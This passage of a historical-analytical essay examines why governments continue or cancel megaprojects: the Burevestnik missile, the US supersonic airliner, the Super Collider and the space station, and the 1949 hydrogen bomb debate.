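The most important test was on 21 October 2025. General Valery Gerasimov, the head of the Russian armed forces, told Putin that the missile had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours on nuclear power, and that its manoeuvres had shown it could evade defences. Norwegian military intelligence confirmed the flight, but the distance and time are Russia's figures. They imply an average speed of about 930 kilometres an hour, which is roughly that of an airliner and a quarter of what Pluto's designers intended. *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (Brumfiel and Jin, 2026) describes the missile flying in loops for hours over the Arctic.

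The test makes it hard to dismiss Burevestnik as a bluff, but its military value is less clear. Podvig told The Moscow Times that it is much like other Russian cruise missiles apart from its engine and range (*What We Know About Russia's Latest Test of the Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile*, 2025). The range would let it approach from unexpected directions. Eight experts told Reuters they doubted it would do much to change the nuclear balance (Ivanyshyn, *Russia tests nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile, Moscow claims*).

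After the 2025 flight, Putin announced that testing was complete, but in August 2026 ships and both of Russia's missile-tracking aircraft gathered around Novaya Zemlya again. The Norwegian analyst Thord Are Iversen told The Insider that everything seemed to be in place for more flights. Iversen knew of no monitoring network that had detected radiation after earlier flights, but added that detection also depends on the wind.

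### What had changed since 1964

In 1964, Pluto's supporters argued that an effective defence against ballistic missiles would not stop a low-flying missile. No such defence existed when McNamara turned Pluto down, and the ABM Treaty later helped to prevent one for thirty years. Putin made a similar case for Burevestnik. Liang and Karamitsu report that he justified it by the American withdrawal from the treaty and by concern about American missile defences. Analysts cited by Ivanyshyn think Burevestnik became more important to the Kremlin in January 2025, when the White House announced plans for Golden Dome, a missile shield for the United States.

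This supports the view that Pluto was cancelled because there was no use for it, since interest returned when ballistic missiles looked less certain to get through. But ballistic missiles still look quite certain to get through. CSIS's *Russia’s Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile* points out that Russia can already strike the United States with a large part of its existing forces. Burevestnik is also slow enough for a fighter to catch if it is detected. It makes some sense as a hedge against much better American defences in the future, but it is expensive.

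Some of the old objections also matter less in Russia. Pluto might have had to cross allied countries to reach its targets, while a Russian missile can reach North America over the Arctic and the open ocean. Russia has a remote place to test and continued after a fatal accident. Provocativeness, which may have counted against Pluto in Washington, may be part of Burevestnik's appeal to Moscow. *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* (Desyatnikov, 2026) treats the missile as one of several theatrical demonstrations meant to support Russia's nuclear threats, and argues that they mostly exposed how far Russia's capabilities lagged behind its propaganda.

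Putin seemed far more interested in systems such as Burevestnik and Poseidon than in Russia's main nuclear forces, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which notes that the share of modern weapons in those forces fell from 95 to 92 percent in 2025. In 1964 a congressional committee refused to pay for Pluto until somebody stated a military requirement. Russia developed Burevestnik without settling on one. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025) reports that at the meeting about the October 2025 flight, Putin told his commanders they still had to decide what kind of weapon it was and how they might use it.

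## Why did the United States give up its supersonic airliner?

In June 1963 President Kennedy committed the US government to developing an airliner that would fly at more than twice the speed of sound. Its supporters, like those of the nuclear-powered bomber, mainly wanted to stay ahead of foreign rivals. Over the next eight years the government spent nearly a billion dollars on the supersonic transport, or SST. Congress ended the project in 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype of its winning design, the 2707.

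### The race with Concorde

Britain and France were already developing a supersonic airliner, Concorde, and the Soviet Union was working on the Tu-144. Concorde looked like a serious threat once Pan American World Airways announced that it had taken options to buy six. A committee under Vice-President Johnson recommended an American plane in early June, and Kennedy announced one within days. Supporters feared that foreign control of the market would damage American prestige, the balance of payments and one of the country's strongest industries. Kennedy made the announcement at the Air Force Academy, where it also reassured officers who had recently lost the B-70 bomber.

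*The Supersonic Transport*, a 1970s history that sides with the plane's critics, compares the competition to build supersonic airliners to the arms race. Other countries had responded to the American lead in ordinary jets by planning a faster aircraft, and the Americans then planned an even faster one. Officials seemed to realise that supersonic airliners were premature and might make flying more expensive, but they saw no way out of the competition.

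The economic case was weak from the start. Kennedy's proposal used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, which had concluded that "there is no economic justification for an SST program". Even the manufacturers competing for the contract could make only a marginal case that the plane would compete with large ordinary jets.

Kennedy told Congress that the country might be justified in stopping the project if engineers could not solve the technical problems, the plane would lose money, or its sonic booms would disturb the public too much.

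### How the plane outgrew its limits

An aircraft flying faster than sound drags a shock wave behind it, like the bow wave of a boat. People on the ground hear a bang, called a sonic boom, as the wave passes. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it stays supersonic, not only when it passes the speed of sound, and reaches a strip of ground tens of miles wide. Engineers measure a boom by the sudden rise in air pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). Normal air pressure is about 2,100 psf, so a boom of 2 psf raises it by only a tenth of a percent, but the rise is so abrupt that it can break windows.

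Kennedy's proposal included a scale of expected public reactions to sonic booms. Officials thought the public would accept 1 pound per square foot (psf). They expected scattered reactions at 1.5 psf and thought reactions were probable at 2 psf, especially at night. They compared 2.5 psf, the highest level the proposal considered, to thunder or an explosion at close range.

| | Kennedy's target, 1963 | Boeing's design, 1969 |
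|---|---|---|
| Weight | 350,000 pounds | 750,000 pounds |
| Boom while cruising | under 1.5 psf | 2 psf |
| Boom while accelerating | under 2 psf | 3.5 psf |
| Engine noise | no more than ordinary jets of 1963 | far more than any jet of 1969 |

Much of the plane's growth followed from the failure of Boeing's "swing wing", which was meant to pivot to suit both slow and fast flight. Boeing had won the contract with this design, but after another year of work it admitted that the machinery to hold and move the wing was too heavy. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the project, could then choose a less economical plane of the original size, a larger plane with a louder boom, or no plane. It chose the larger plane, and an official told the *New York Times*, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom."

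As designers struggled to save weight, the FAA also picked General Electric's engine over a relatively quiet one from Pratt & Whitney.

But the FAA could not really improve the plane's economics by accepting a louder boom. A larger plane spreads its costs over more seats, but if people on the ground would not tolerate the boom, the plane could fly at full speed only over the sea. Airlines would then have fewer routes worth flying and would buy fewer planes. Many of the FAA's market forecasts avoided this problem by assuming that the SST would fly supersonically over land.

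### The Oklahoma City test

The FAA already had reason to doubt this assumption. In 1964 it exposed the 300,000 people of Oklahoma City to about 1,200 sonic booms over five months, at eight a day. The booms averaged 1.3 pounds per square foot. At the end, 73 percent of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with booms of that strength. More than 15,000 people complained, and almost 5,000 filed claims for broken glass and plaster, for which the government paid $218,000.

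About a quarter of the city did not expect to get used to the booms, even after hearing them for five months, though a supporter could still read the 73 percent as approval. The 1969 design would have produced a boom 50 percent stronger than these while cruising. Government science advisers increasingly doubted that airliners could ever fly supersonically over populated areas, but the FAA stayed optimistic. General Jewell Maxwell, who directed the project, said in 1968 that people would come to accept the boom as they had accepted other unpleasant side effects of progress in transport.

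### Two reviews and a decision to proceed

When Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, he ordered two reviews of the SST. A committee of senior officials from across the government carried out one of them, working in panels. The balance-of-payments panel found that the threat from foreign competition was not materialising, because Concorde was noisy, had a limited range and would be expensive to run. Another panel seriously doubted that the American plane could compete with ordinary jets. The environment panel concluded that a very high percentage of the people affected would find the sonic booms intolerable, and it expected lawsuits over noise near airports.

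Richard Garwin, a physicist on the President's Science Advisory Committee, led the other review with a panel of outside technical experts. In the Garwin report, the panel went further than the officials had and recommended "the termination of the development contracts and the withdrawal of Government support".

On 23 September Nixon announced that he would go ahead anyway, because he wanted the United States "to continue to lead the world in air transport". His one concession came through his transportation secretary, John Volpe, who said the SST would not fly supersonically over the United States. By then, all three of Kennedy's dangers had come about, but they did not bind Nixon as conditions, because the decision was still his and he wanted the plane.

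The administration tried to keep both reviews confidential. Representative Henry Reuss got the committee's papers released that autumn, but the Garwin report stayed secret until long after the debate ended. The released papers made little difference at first. In December 1969 the Senate voted 58 to 22 to keep funding the plane, about the same margin as in earlier years. The project's main defenders in the Senate were Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson of Washington, Boeing's home state, who chaired committees that controlled billions of dollars in funding for other senators' favourite programmes.

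### How the vote turned

The opposition had begun with very few people. Suisman's *The Great Boomdoggle* traces its first phase to Bo Lundberg, a Swedish aviation expert who campaigned almost alone until 1966. One of Lundberg's articles caught the attention of William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, who helped found the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in March 1967. Shurcliff ran the League from home on evenings and weekends. In his attic, he built a machine for addressing newsletters, partly out of rubber bands and an old bicycle grip.

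The league grew to about 4,000 members. Shurcliff's press releases appeared in an average of five newspapers a day in 1967 and 1968, and many papers reprinted his maps of "bang zones", the areas that would hear regular booms. His handbook on the SST sold more than 100,000 copies. He also bought 10,000 copies at 16 cents each and mailed them to members of Congress, airline officials and anyone else he thought should read it.

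In early 1970 Laurence Moss, a young engineer who had worked on transport policy as a White House fellow, brought the groups opposing the plane together in the Coalition Against the SST. A wealthy schoolteacher provided the first money. The coalition lobbied on the plane's economics as well as its sonic boom. With two Senate aides, it persuaded fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman to John Kenneth Galbraith, to publish statements opposing the plane on economic grounds. When the Transportation Department sent each member of Congress a map of the SST contracts his state could expect, the economist George Eads drew another, showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they got back.

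After the president's science adviser mentioned Garwin's secret report in public, Garwin testified against the plane. He told Congress that each time Boeing missed a specification, the FAA issued an easier one. His most quoted line was that an SST taking off would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets at once. He put the SST at 125 decibels, on a scale adjusted for how people hear aircraft, and the limit for new ordinary jets at 108. A difference of 17 decibels means about 50 times the sound energy, so his arithmetic was right. But perceived loudness does not rise in proportion to energy. By the usual rule that an increase of 10 decibels sounds twice as loud, people near the airport would have judged an SST to be a little over three times as loud as one jumbo jet.

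A newer worry was damage to the upper atmosphere. In May 1970 Russell Train, who chaired the president's Council on Environmental Quality, testified that 500 supersonic airliners might in time increase the water vapour at the heights where they flew by 50 to 100 percent. The water could destroy some of the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Many people had dismissed such fears until a senior official raised them. The Harvard Crimson's *House Votes Down SST, 218-204* reports that by the eve of the final House vote, Senator William Proxmire, the plane's leading opponent, was warning that it would cause more skin cancer. The science was unsettled, and a few years later researchers thought that water vapour might matter less than Train had suggested and that nitrogen oxides from the engines might matter much more.

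The votes below decided the matter. The Senate counts come from Voteview, a database of votes in Congress, and the House counts come from the Congressional Record (1971).

| Date | Chamber | For the SST | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 1969 | Senate | 58 | 22 |
| 3 December 1970 | Senate | 41 | 52 |
| 18 March 1971 | House, first vote | 204 | 217 |
| 18 March 1971 | House, second vote | 203 | 216 |
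| 24 March 1971 | Senate | 46 | 51 |
| 19 May 1971 | Senate | 37 | 58 |

Other sources give slightly different figures for the House, though none of the differences affects the outcome. The Crimson has 218 to 204, and Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 15* has 215 to 204 for the second vote. Several members corrected or withdrew their votes on the floor, which may explain some of the differences.

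After the Senate's vote in December 1970, the two chambers could not agree, and Congress extended funding only until the end of March. It then cut off the money in votes on 18 and 24 March 1971. In May the House tried to revive the plane with $85 million meant for closing the project down, but the Senate refused. The Senate then voted 92 to 3 to repay the manufacturers and airlines what they had invested, according to Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971). Airlines had by then ordered 122 of the planes, and HistoryLink counts 7,500 layoffs.

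### Cost or protest?

Suisman argues that sonic booms were the key to defeating the airliner, and calls the victory a landmark for the environmental movement. The FAA's short history, *The Next Era of Supersonic Flight*, attributes the cancellation to "high costs and slow development". It also mentions the public's dislike of the booms, but connects it mainly with the later ban on supersonic flights over land.

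The timing supports Suisman's account. The economic objections were as old as the project, and for seven years they had not stopped it. The Senate votes of December 1969 and December 1970 are especially useful evidence because almost the same senators cast them. Between the votes, the environment became a national issue, and opponents used the SST against senators who were running for re-election. An aide to Magnuson later said that the two Washington senators had called, cajoled and pressured colleagues as usual, but that this no longer worked once the whole country was watching.

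But the administration's request had also risen, from $96 million in 1969 to $290 million in 1970, because Boeing was finally ready to build. The economy was weak, and the Vietnam War was expensive. So the comparison can't fully separate the effect of protest from the effect of cost.

The House debate of 18 March suggests that the reason was cost. By then the administration had promised that the SST would not fly supersonically over the country. Nixon had also pledged, in *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, that production would wait until "all environmental concerns" were satisfied. The House was voting on two prototypes and 100 hours of test flights, and the measure barred spending on commercial production. Two planes could not have harmed the ozone layer. If the environment had been the only objection, these concessions should have won back some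 support.

Sidney Yates, the Illinois Democrat who moved to strike the plane's funding, objected first to the expense. He said the prototypes would cost about $1.5 billion and the first commercial plane another $3 billion to $4 billion, which Boeing would ask Congress for because nobody else would lend that much. Concorde's budget had already grown from $400 million to more than $2 billion. Yates also objected that taxpayers would be paying for a privately owned plane. Edith Green of Oregon said she did not believe the plane would bring environmental collapse, but she would vote against it because hospitals, pensions and schools needed the money more. James Hanley of New York, who had supported the plane under two presidents, now wanted private investors to pay for the rest. He also gave weight to the environmentalists' testimony.

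Speeches are an imperfect guide to motives. Yates could already count on the environmentalists, so he had good reason to aim his arguments at members who worried about spending. Some people who mentioned cost might never have looked closely at the plane without the protests.

Supporters talked mostly about jobs and the lead over foreign rivals. They expected 150,000 jobs at full production, although only about 14,000 people then worked on the plane. They also warned that stopping would waste the $884 million already committed, but money that nobody can recover is not a reason to spend more. Friedman argued, in a reply that Green read to the House, that if the plane could not pay its way, jobs building it were no better than jobs raking leaves.

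The House rejected funding for the plane by 13 votes, so seven members could have saved it by switching sides. Time's *How the SST Died* notes that almost half the House Republicans and 17 Republican senators voted against Nixon, which an environmental campaign alone would probably not have achieved. But without the campaign, Congress would most likely have approved the money by a wide margin, as it had in 1966, 1967 and 1969. Protest made members take the project's poor economics seriously, and the economics then persuaded people who cared little about ozone. The sonic boom was an economic problem as well as an environmental one, because it would have kept the plane off many of its most profitable routes.

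The United States gave up its supersonic transport (SST) largely because the plane had little use. Ordinary jets already carried people across the Atlantic, and Moss calculated that the SST would burn about twice as much fuel per seat-mile as a Boeing 747. It would cut the crossing from six hours to three, but most of the taxpayers funding it would never fly on it.

### What happened to Concorde and the Tu-144

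During the House debate, William Randall of Missouri warned that if Congress cancelled the SST, the Russians, British and French would "literally take over the skies of our world". The United States gave up its airliner without requiring its rivals to do the same, and both rival projects continued, so this was a fair test of his prediction.

Randall was badly wrong, because airlines did not turn to Concorde once its American competitor was gone. Pan American and TWA gave up their options in January 1973, and most other airlines did the same. Only British Airways and Air France bought Concordes, and together they put 14 into service. The Soviet Tu-144, one of which broke up in the air at the 1973 Paris Air Show, carried passengers for about seven months in 1977 and 1978. American companies continued to dominate the market for subsonic jets.

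The United States did hurt Concorde's prospects. In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the country, which airlines had expected. (*The Supersonic Transport* dates the ban to 1972, but the FAA's own documents date it to 1973.) Fuel prices also rose sharply at the end of that year. Boeing's SST might have done better than Concorde, since it would have carried 298 passengers rather than 128. But it too would have needed fuel and ocean routes, and Boeing would have had to sell 300 to 500 of them before the government could expect its money back.

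Concorde could land in the United States, but it could not fly at supersonic speed over land. *Concorde (SST) Landing* (1976), from LCV, an environmental group that scores votes in Congress, records that the Senate voted 50 to 31 against using airport funds to keep the plane from landing. The officials who reviewed the SST in 1969 had correctly told Nixon that Concorde was not much of a threat.

### The return of supersonic flight

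The 1973 rule limited speed rather than noise. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that the agency banned flight above the speed of sound, except with special permission, because researchers could not then identify a level of boom that people would accept and had no good way to monitor or control booms. Even then, the agency said that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground.

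In January 2025 the XB-1, a small test jet built by Boom Supersonic, broke the sound barrier over the Mojave Desert. On 10 February it flew supersonically without its boom reaching the ground. On 6 June President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal its ban on civil supersonic flight over land. The order's title, "Leading the World in Supersonic Flight", is close to the reason Nixon gave in 1969 for backing the airliner.

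The XB-1 used a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in warm air, and the air near the ground is usually warmer than the air where jets cruise, so the shock wave speeds up as it descends and bends back upwards. In still air, the wave turns back before reaching the surface if the aircraft flies no faster than the speed of sound at the ground. The speed of sound is about 760 miles an hour at the ground and about 660 at cruising height, so the aircraft can fly at up to roughly 1.15 times the local speed of sound. Wind and temperature raise or lower this limit.

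At the end of June 2026 the FAA proposed replacing the ban with a limit on the strength of the boom. Operators could fly supersonically over land if they showed that the pressure at the surface would not exceed 0.11 psf. That limit is about a twelfth of the average boom in Oklahoma City and an eighteenth of what the Boeing would have produced while cruising. The FAA based the figure partly on NASA flights that produced only a low rumble on the ground, about as loud as background street noise.

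The limit makes the planes much less useful than the publicity suggests. The FAA's website says supersonic flights could cut travel times "by half or more". Airliners now cruise at 550 to 600 miles an hour, so a plane flying at 760 would save only about a fifth to a quarter of the cruising time. To halve the time, it would have to fly much faster than the cutoff, and its boom would then reach the ground.

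NASA's X-59 is an attempt to make that boom tolerable. Its long, thin shape is meant to spread out the shock waves so that people hear a thump, which NASA compares to a car door closing. It first flew on 28 October 2025 and first went supersonic on 5 June 2026. NASA plans to fly it over communities and survey residents, much as the FAA did in Oklahoma City with far louder aircraft. The proposed rule would not allow booms of this kind above 0.11 psf, because the FAA wants more research first. The agency does not expect an international standard for them before 2031.

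Public comments on the proposal closed on 17 August, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026). Before manufacturers can certify an airliner, they also need a rule on take-off and landing noise, the subject of Garwin's best-known complaint. In *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026), the FAA promised to propose this rule by the end of the year and finish both rules by mid-2027. AIN's *FAA proposes noise rule supersonic flight over land* (2026) reports that the House passed a bill on supersonic flight in March, and Congress was still considering it in August. The 1973 ban remains in force until the FAA finishes its rule or Congress acts.

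## When does cost stop a megaproject?

The US House of Representatives dropped the American supersonic airliner in 1971 mainly because of its cost, but Britain and France kept building Concorde while its budget grew fivefold. Two votes by the same legislators in the same week allow a fairer comparison. On 23 June 1993 the House voted 216 to 215 to keep a planned space station. The next day it voted 280 to 150 to end the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator already under construction in Texas. At least 66 members backed the station but not the collider.

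### Two projects before one Congress

The collider would have sent protons in opposite directions around a tunnel more than 50 miles long and smashed them together at 40 trillion electron volts (TeV), about 20 times the energy of the most powerful American machine. Physicists wanted it largely to find the Higgs boson, a particle that would help explain why other particles have mass. The station was to be an orbiting laboratory with a permanent crew. President Reagan announced the station in 1984 and endorsed the collider in 1987.

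*Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion* (Victor Rezendes, 1993), a report from Congress's auditors, traces the collider's cost estimates. *NASA's Space Station Program* (Marcia Smith, 2001), from the Congressional Research Service, traces the space station's. *Good-bye to the SSC*, by the historian Daniel Kevles, describes where the collider's money went.

| | Collider | Space station |
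|---|---|---|
| First estimate | $5.3 billion (1987) | $8 billion (1984) |
| Later estimates | $8.25 billion (1991), over $11 billion (1993) | $38.3 billion (1990), $30 billion (1991), $17.4 billion (late 1993, new design) |
| Spent by 1993 | about $2 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Work done | about a fifth, with 11 to 15 miles of tunnel | little hardware built, none launched |
| Contracts | research grants in about 30 states, most large contracts in five | a majority of congressional districts, according to a critic |
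| Foreign partners | about $15 million received of $1.7 billion sought | Europe, Canada and Japan from 1988, Russia from September 1993 |

Smith warned that the station's estimates are not directly comparable. The $8 billion estimate excluded launches but included two automated platforms that NASA later dropped. The $38.3 billion estimate included launches, and the $17.4 billion estimate excluded them. Still, it is hard to argue that NASA had controlled its costs better than the collider's managers, since it had spent more than five times as much as they had and had not launched any part of the station.

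Much of the last increase in the collider's estimated cost came from earlier omissions and a longer schedule, and had little to do with tunnels or magnets. About $1.2 billion was for items that the Energy Department had left out of its 1991 figure, including much of the cost of the detectors. At least $1.6 billion more came from President Clinton's proposal to extend construction by three years, which would have lowered annual spending but raised the total. For the space station, Clinton instead had NASA produce a new design. NASA missed the target of $9 billion over five years but offered a smaller, cheaper station, so members of Congress could vote for it and still claim to be cutting spending.

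The House voted on both projects repeatedly. In each pair of numbers below, the first is the vote to keep the project.

| | Station | Collider |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 240–173 | 251–165 |
| 1992 | 237–181 | 181–232 |
| June 1993 | 216–215, then 220–196 | 150–280 |
| October 1993 | – | 143–282 |
| 1994 | 278–155 | – |

In 1991 the collider had slightly more support in Congress than the space station. A year later it had lost 70 votes, although the Energy Department still estimated its cost at $8.25 billion. Some members may have stopped believing that estimate, but the country was also in a recession, Congress had capped this kind of spending in 1990, and the expected foreign money had not come.

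The station's one-vote win was on a bill that only set spending limits for NASA, so it was less decisive than it sounds. Five days later, the station survived by 24 votes on the bill that provided the money, which AIP's *House Approves Space Station Funding; Outlook on SSC, NSF* (1993) called an unexpectedly wide margin. The Senate saved the collider in 1992 and voted 57 to 42 for it again in September 1993, but the House still refused to fund it in October.

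### Who paid and who benefited

The Reagan and Bush administrations had promised Congress that a third of the money for the Superconducting Super Collider would come from outside the federal government. Texas pledged $1 billion. Other countries were supposed to provide $1.7 billion, much of it from Japan, but Japan pledged nothing. The space station's partners, by contrast, had signed a formal agreement and were to supply their own laboratories. *Big Science and the Large Hadron Collider* (2011) counts this agreement among the station's advantages. Kevles gives foreign money less weight, because Congress had never been sure it wanted partners if that meant sharing the collider's jobs and technology.

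The jobs themselves mattered more. The collider's supporters counted about 20,000 contracts across most states, but Texas got the largest share of the big ones. A spokesman for the project told AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) that it was "big enough to be visible" but did not support enough jobs around the country to protect it. *Congress, Constituency, And Jobs* (Handberg, 2001) also attributes the space station's survival to how NASA spread its contracts. The physicist Steven Weinberg, who had campaigned for the collider, recalled that members of Congress praised it until the government chose a site, then turned against it because the site was in someone else's district. In Scientific American's *Science Is the 99 Percent*, Weinberg suggests that a more expensive project can be safer because it has more work to share out.

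Local contracts did not win every vote for the space station. *House OKs Space Station by 1 Vote* (Los Angeles Times, 1993) lists 18 of California's 52 House members as voting to kill it, though companies in the state held more than $6 billion in station contracts. Charles Schumer of New York calculated that each of the station's 153 jobs in his state cost taxpayers $126,666, and called the station a boondoggle.

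The end of the Cold War hurt both projects. For decades physicists had won money partly because their work might matter to national security. Senator Dave Durenberger said he would have kept funding the collider if the country had been competing scientifically with a power like the Soviet Union. Kevles thinks the collider ended mainly because physicists could no longer make this argument and the project's benefits were narrowly spread.

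But the station had also lost its Soviet rival, so the end of the Cold War cannot by itself explain why only one of the two projects survived. Supporters of both said their project would employ people from the shrinking defence industry. The station also gained a diplomatic purpose in September 1993, when Clinton made Russia a partner, partly to persuade it to stop spreading missile technology. The partnership came too late to affect the June votes, but AIP (1994) credits it, along with the redesign and cost-cutting, for the station's much wider margin the following year.

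### Why overruns predict so little

The collider's cost estimate had doubled, but an overrun doesn't show which few projects governments will cancel, because almost all large projects overrun. Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher at Oxford, has collected data on more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries, going back to 1910. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* reports that 91.5 percent of them went over budget, over schedule or both. NASA launched the James Webb Space Telescope even though it went 450 percent over budget.

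Flyvbjerg argues in *What You Should Know about Megaprojects and Why* that the worst projects often win approval over better ones because their backers underestimate the risks and exaggerate the benefits. If so, many projects are bound to overrun from the day a government approves them.

Better results don't usually make up for the extra cost either. Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure Projects* (2021) summarises Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester's study of projects from 1927 to 2013. In every category of project, costs were on average higher than forecast and benefits were lower, and the categories with the largest overruns tended to have the largest shortfalls in benefits. A government finishing a project is therefore weak evidence that the project was worth finishing.

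Walsh and Walker argue in *Re-Evaluating Megaproject Cost Overruns* that comparing a project's first and final costs is misleading when the project has changed. They examined only three projects, all in the Gulf states, but the objection applies here too. Part of the increase in the collider's estimate by 1991 came from design changes that would have made it better and more reliable. The planned station, by contrast, had become less capable, so its figures understate how much more NASA was asking for the same capabilities.

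The 91.5 percent figure also groups projects that finished a little late with those that cost five times their budget. Data of this kind are a poor guide to cancellation, because only finished projects have a final cost to compare with the forecast.

### Money already spent

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to keep funding a failing project because of what has already gone into it. The psychologist Barry Staw tested this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) by asking 240 business students to divide an imaginary company's research money between two divisions. Some of the students had earlier picked one division and then learned that it had done badly. They gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million, while students who had inherited the same bad choice gave it about $9 million. The money was imaginary and nobody had voters to answer to, so the size of the effect may not carry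 over to a legislature.

*Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, predicted that Congress would become more likely to keep funding the collider as investment grew and construction advanced, even if costs rose and other countries did not contribute. The House voted to end the project two months later.

Staw's result suggests that newcomers should find it easier to stop a project, because they had no part in starting it. In October 1993, 81 of the 113 first-term members who voted opposed the collider, or 72 percent. The other members voted against it 200 to 111, or 64 percent, so it would have lost even without the newcomers' votes. The gap between the two groups is in the expected direction but small, and many of the newcomers had also campaigned on cutting spending.

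Canceling the Super Collider also made sense to anyone who ignored the $2 billion already spent and thought the physics was worth less than the roughly $9 billion needed to finish it. GAO's *Additional Funds for Terminating the Super Collider Are Not Justified* (1994) put the cost of closing the project at $568 million, and Texas wanted a refund of $539 million on top of that. Together, these amounts were about an eighth of the cost of finishing it.

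### How Europe took over the search

Members of Congress who respected the physics could support a cheaper way of doing it. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was planning the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), with a collision energy of 14 TeV, about a third of the SSC's. *Risks and Benefits of Building the SSC* (1988) had already listed joining that project among Congress's options. The space station's supporters had a stronger argument against substitutes, because many of them regarded keeping Americans in space as the goal.

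CERN could build the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) for less because it already had a tunnel from an earlier machine. *FCC-ee* (2019) suggests that the LHC would probably never have existed without that tunnel. The earlier spending was therefore a good reason to continue. The tunnel in Texas offered no comparable saving, because about four-fifths of the project remained to be built.

The LHC's estimated cost also rose by more than half, from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009. Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb, who wrote a history of the American collider, give several reasons why the LHC survived. More than 20 countries were paying for it. One experienced manager, Lyn Evans, led it throughout, with a team that had worked together for years. When costs jumped in 2001, the problem went to CERN's Council, where the member states' science ministries generally decide by consensus,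 and no parliament could end the project in its annual budget.

Publicly funded American projects must win a vote every year, and a single loss can end them. If a project had a 90 percent chance of surviving each annual vote, and the votes were independent, its chance of surviving ten would be about 35 percent. Real votes are not independent, and a popular project can survive many of them. Between 1991 and 2000, Congress voted 22 times on whether to end the space station and kept it every time. The yearly vote is most dangerous to a project that has already lost its political support. Private spending, such as the money now going into AI data centres, does not depend on a yearly vote.

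An earlier American collider, ISABELLE, had also lost out to CERN. The United States stopped building it in 1983, the year CERN found the particles ISABELLE was mainly supposed to discover. Russia also gave up a large proton collider, UNK, in the early 1990s, according to *Modern and Future Colliders* (2020). That left the LHC as the only candidate for the next big machine of this type.

Cancelling the SSC made a shrinking job market worse for American physicists. *The great high-energy write-off* (Robinson, 2015) puts the lost work at 10,000 person-years. Some physicists in other fields had hoped to receive the money saved, but APS's *Congress Cancels Funding for the SSC* reports that they did not. The biggest beneficiary was CERN's LHC, because American particle physicists successfully lobbied for a larger part in it. Sherwood Boehlert, who had led House opposition to the SSC, welcomed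 the idea of working with CERN.

The American Superconducting Super Collider was due to be finished in 1999 under its 1991 schedule, or in about 2003 under Clinton's. The LHC found the Higgs boson in 2012, so cancelling the American collider probably lengthened the search by around a decade. *Accelerators Beyond The Tevatron?* (2010), an accelerator physicist's account, also puts the setback to the field at a decade or more.

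Europe's success also involved some luck. In 1995 Kevles reported that physicists gave the LHC only a small chance of finding the Higgs boson. The particle turned out to be light enough for the LHC to produce at about half its design energy. The American machine could have searched for much heavier particles, and no other machine took over that part of the search.

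## When do objections from insiders stop a project?

Members of Congress could read the collider's cost estimates for themselves. Other faults in a project are visible mainly to the people who work on it or advise its sponsor, and the sponsor can ignore their objections. In October 1949, eight leading scientists and engineers advised the US Atomic Energy Commission not to develop the hydrogen bomb, but the United States tested one three years later. About a decade after that advice, a few field researchers on short contracts helped stop the commission from using nuclear explosives to dig a harbour in Alaska.

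### The advice of October 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected. Within weeks Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an intensive effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. The Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, whether to pursue it. Eight of the committee's nine members met on 29 and 30 October.

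The General Advisory Committee (1949) objected to the Super but not to nuclear weapons in general. It recommended making more nuclear material, working harder on battlefield weapons and continuing research on "boosting", which uses a little fusion to make an ordinary atomic bomb more efficient. It gave a determined effort to build the Super a better than even chance of success within five years. But only a full test could show whether a design worked, and the members could not tell whether the Super would destroy more area per dollar than existing bombs.

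All eight hoped that nobody would develop the weapon, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unconditional commitment not to build it. They argued that the bomb's only use would be to devastate a vast area, so it "might become a weapon of genocide", and that radioactivity from a few such bombs might affect the whole world. They also warned that the bomb's power had "no inherent limit", a point the other two, Fermi and Rabi, made in different words. The six said that if the Soviet Union built a Super anyway, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

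Fermi and Rabi, the other two, called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build the bomb. The pledge needed no inspectors because a country could not be sure that its bomb worked without testing it, and other countries would very probably detect the test.

### Why Truman overruled them

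In *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), the Atomic Energy Commission's memorandum to President Truman, the commissioners split three to two. The chairman, David Lilienthal, and two colleagues advised against developing the bomb at that time. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and go ahead with the bomb if that failed. All five thought the Soviet Union could probably develop the bomb about as quickly as the United States, and that by 1956 Supers might not add much to the area the United States could destroy in retaliation.

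Truman gave far more weight to the Soviet programme. On 23 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not, and that American restraint would not stop anyone else from building it. They said these considerations "decisively outweigh" the moral objections. Truman complained of "being blitzed into the thing by the military establishment", according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*. He still seems to have had little real doubt about his decision.

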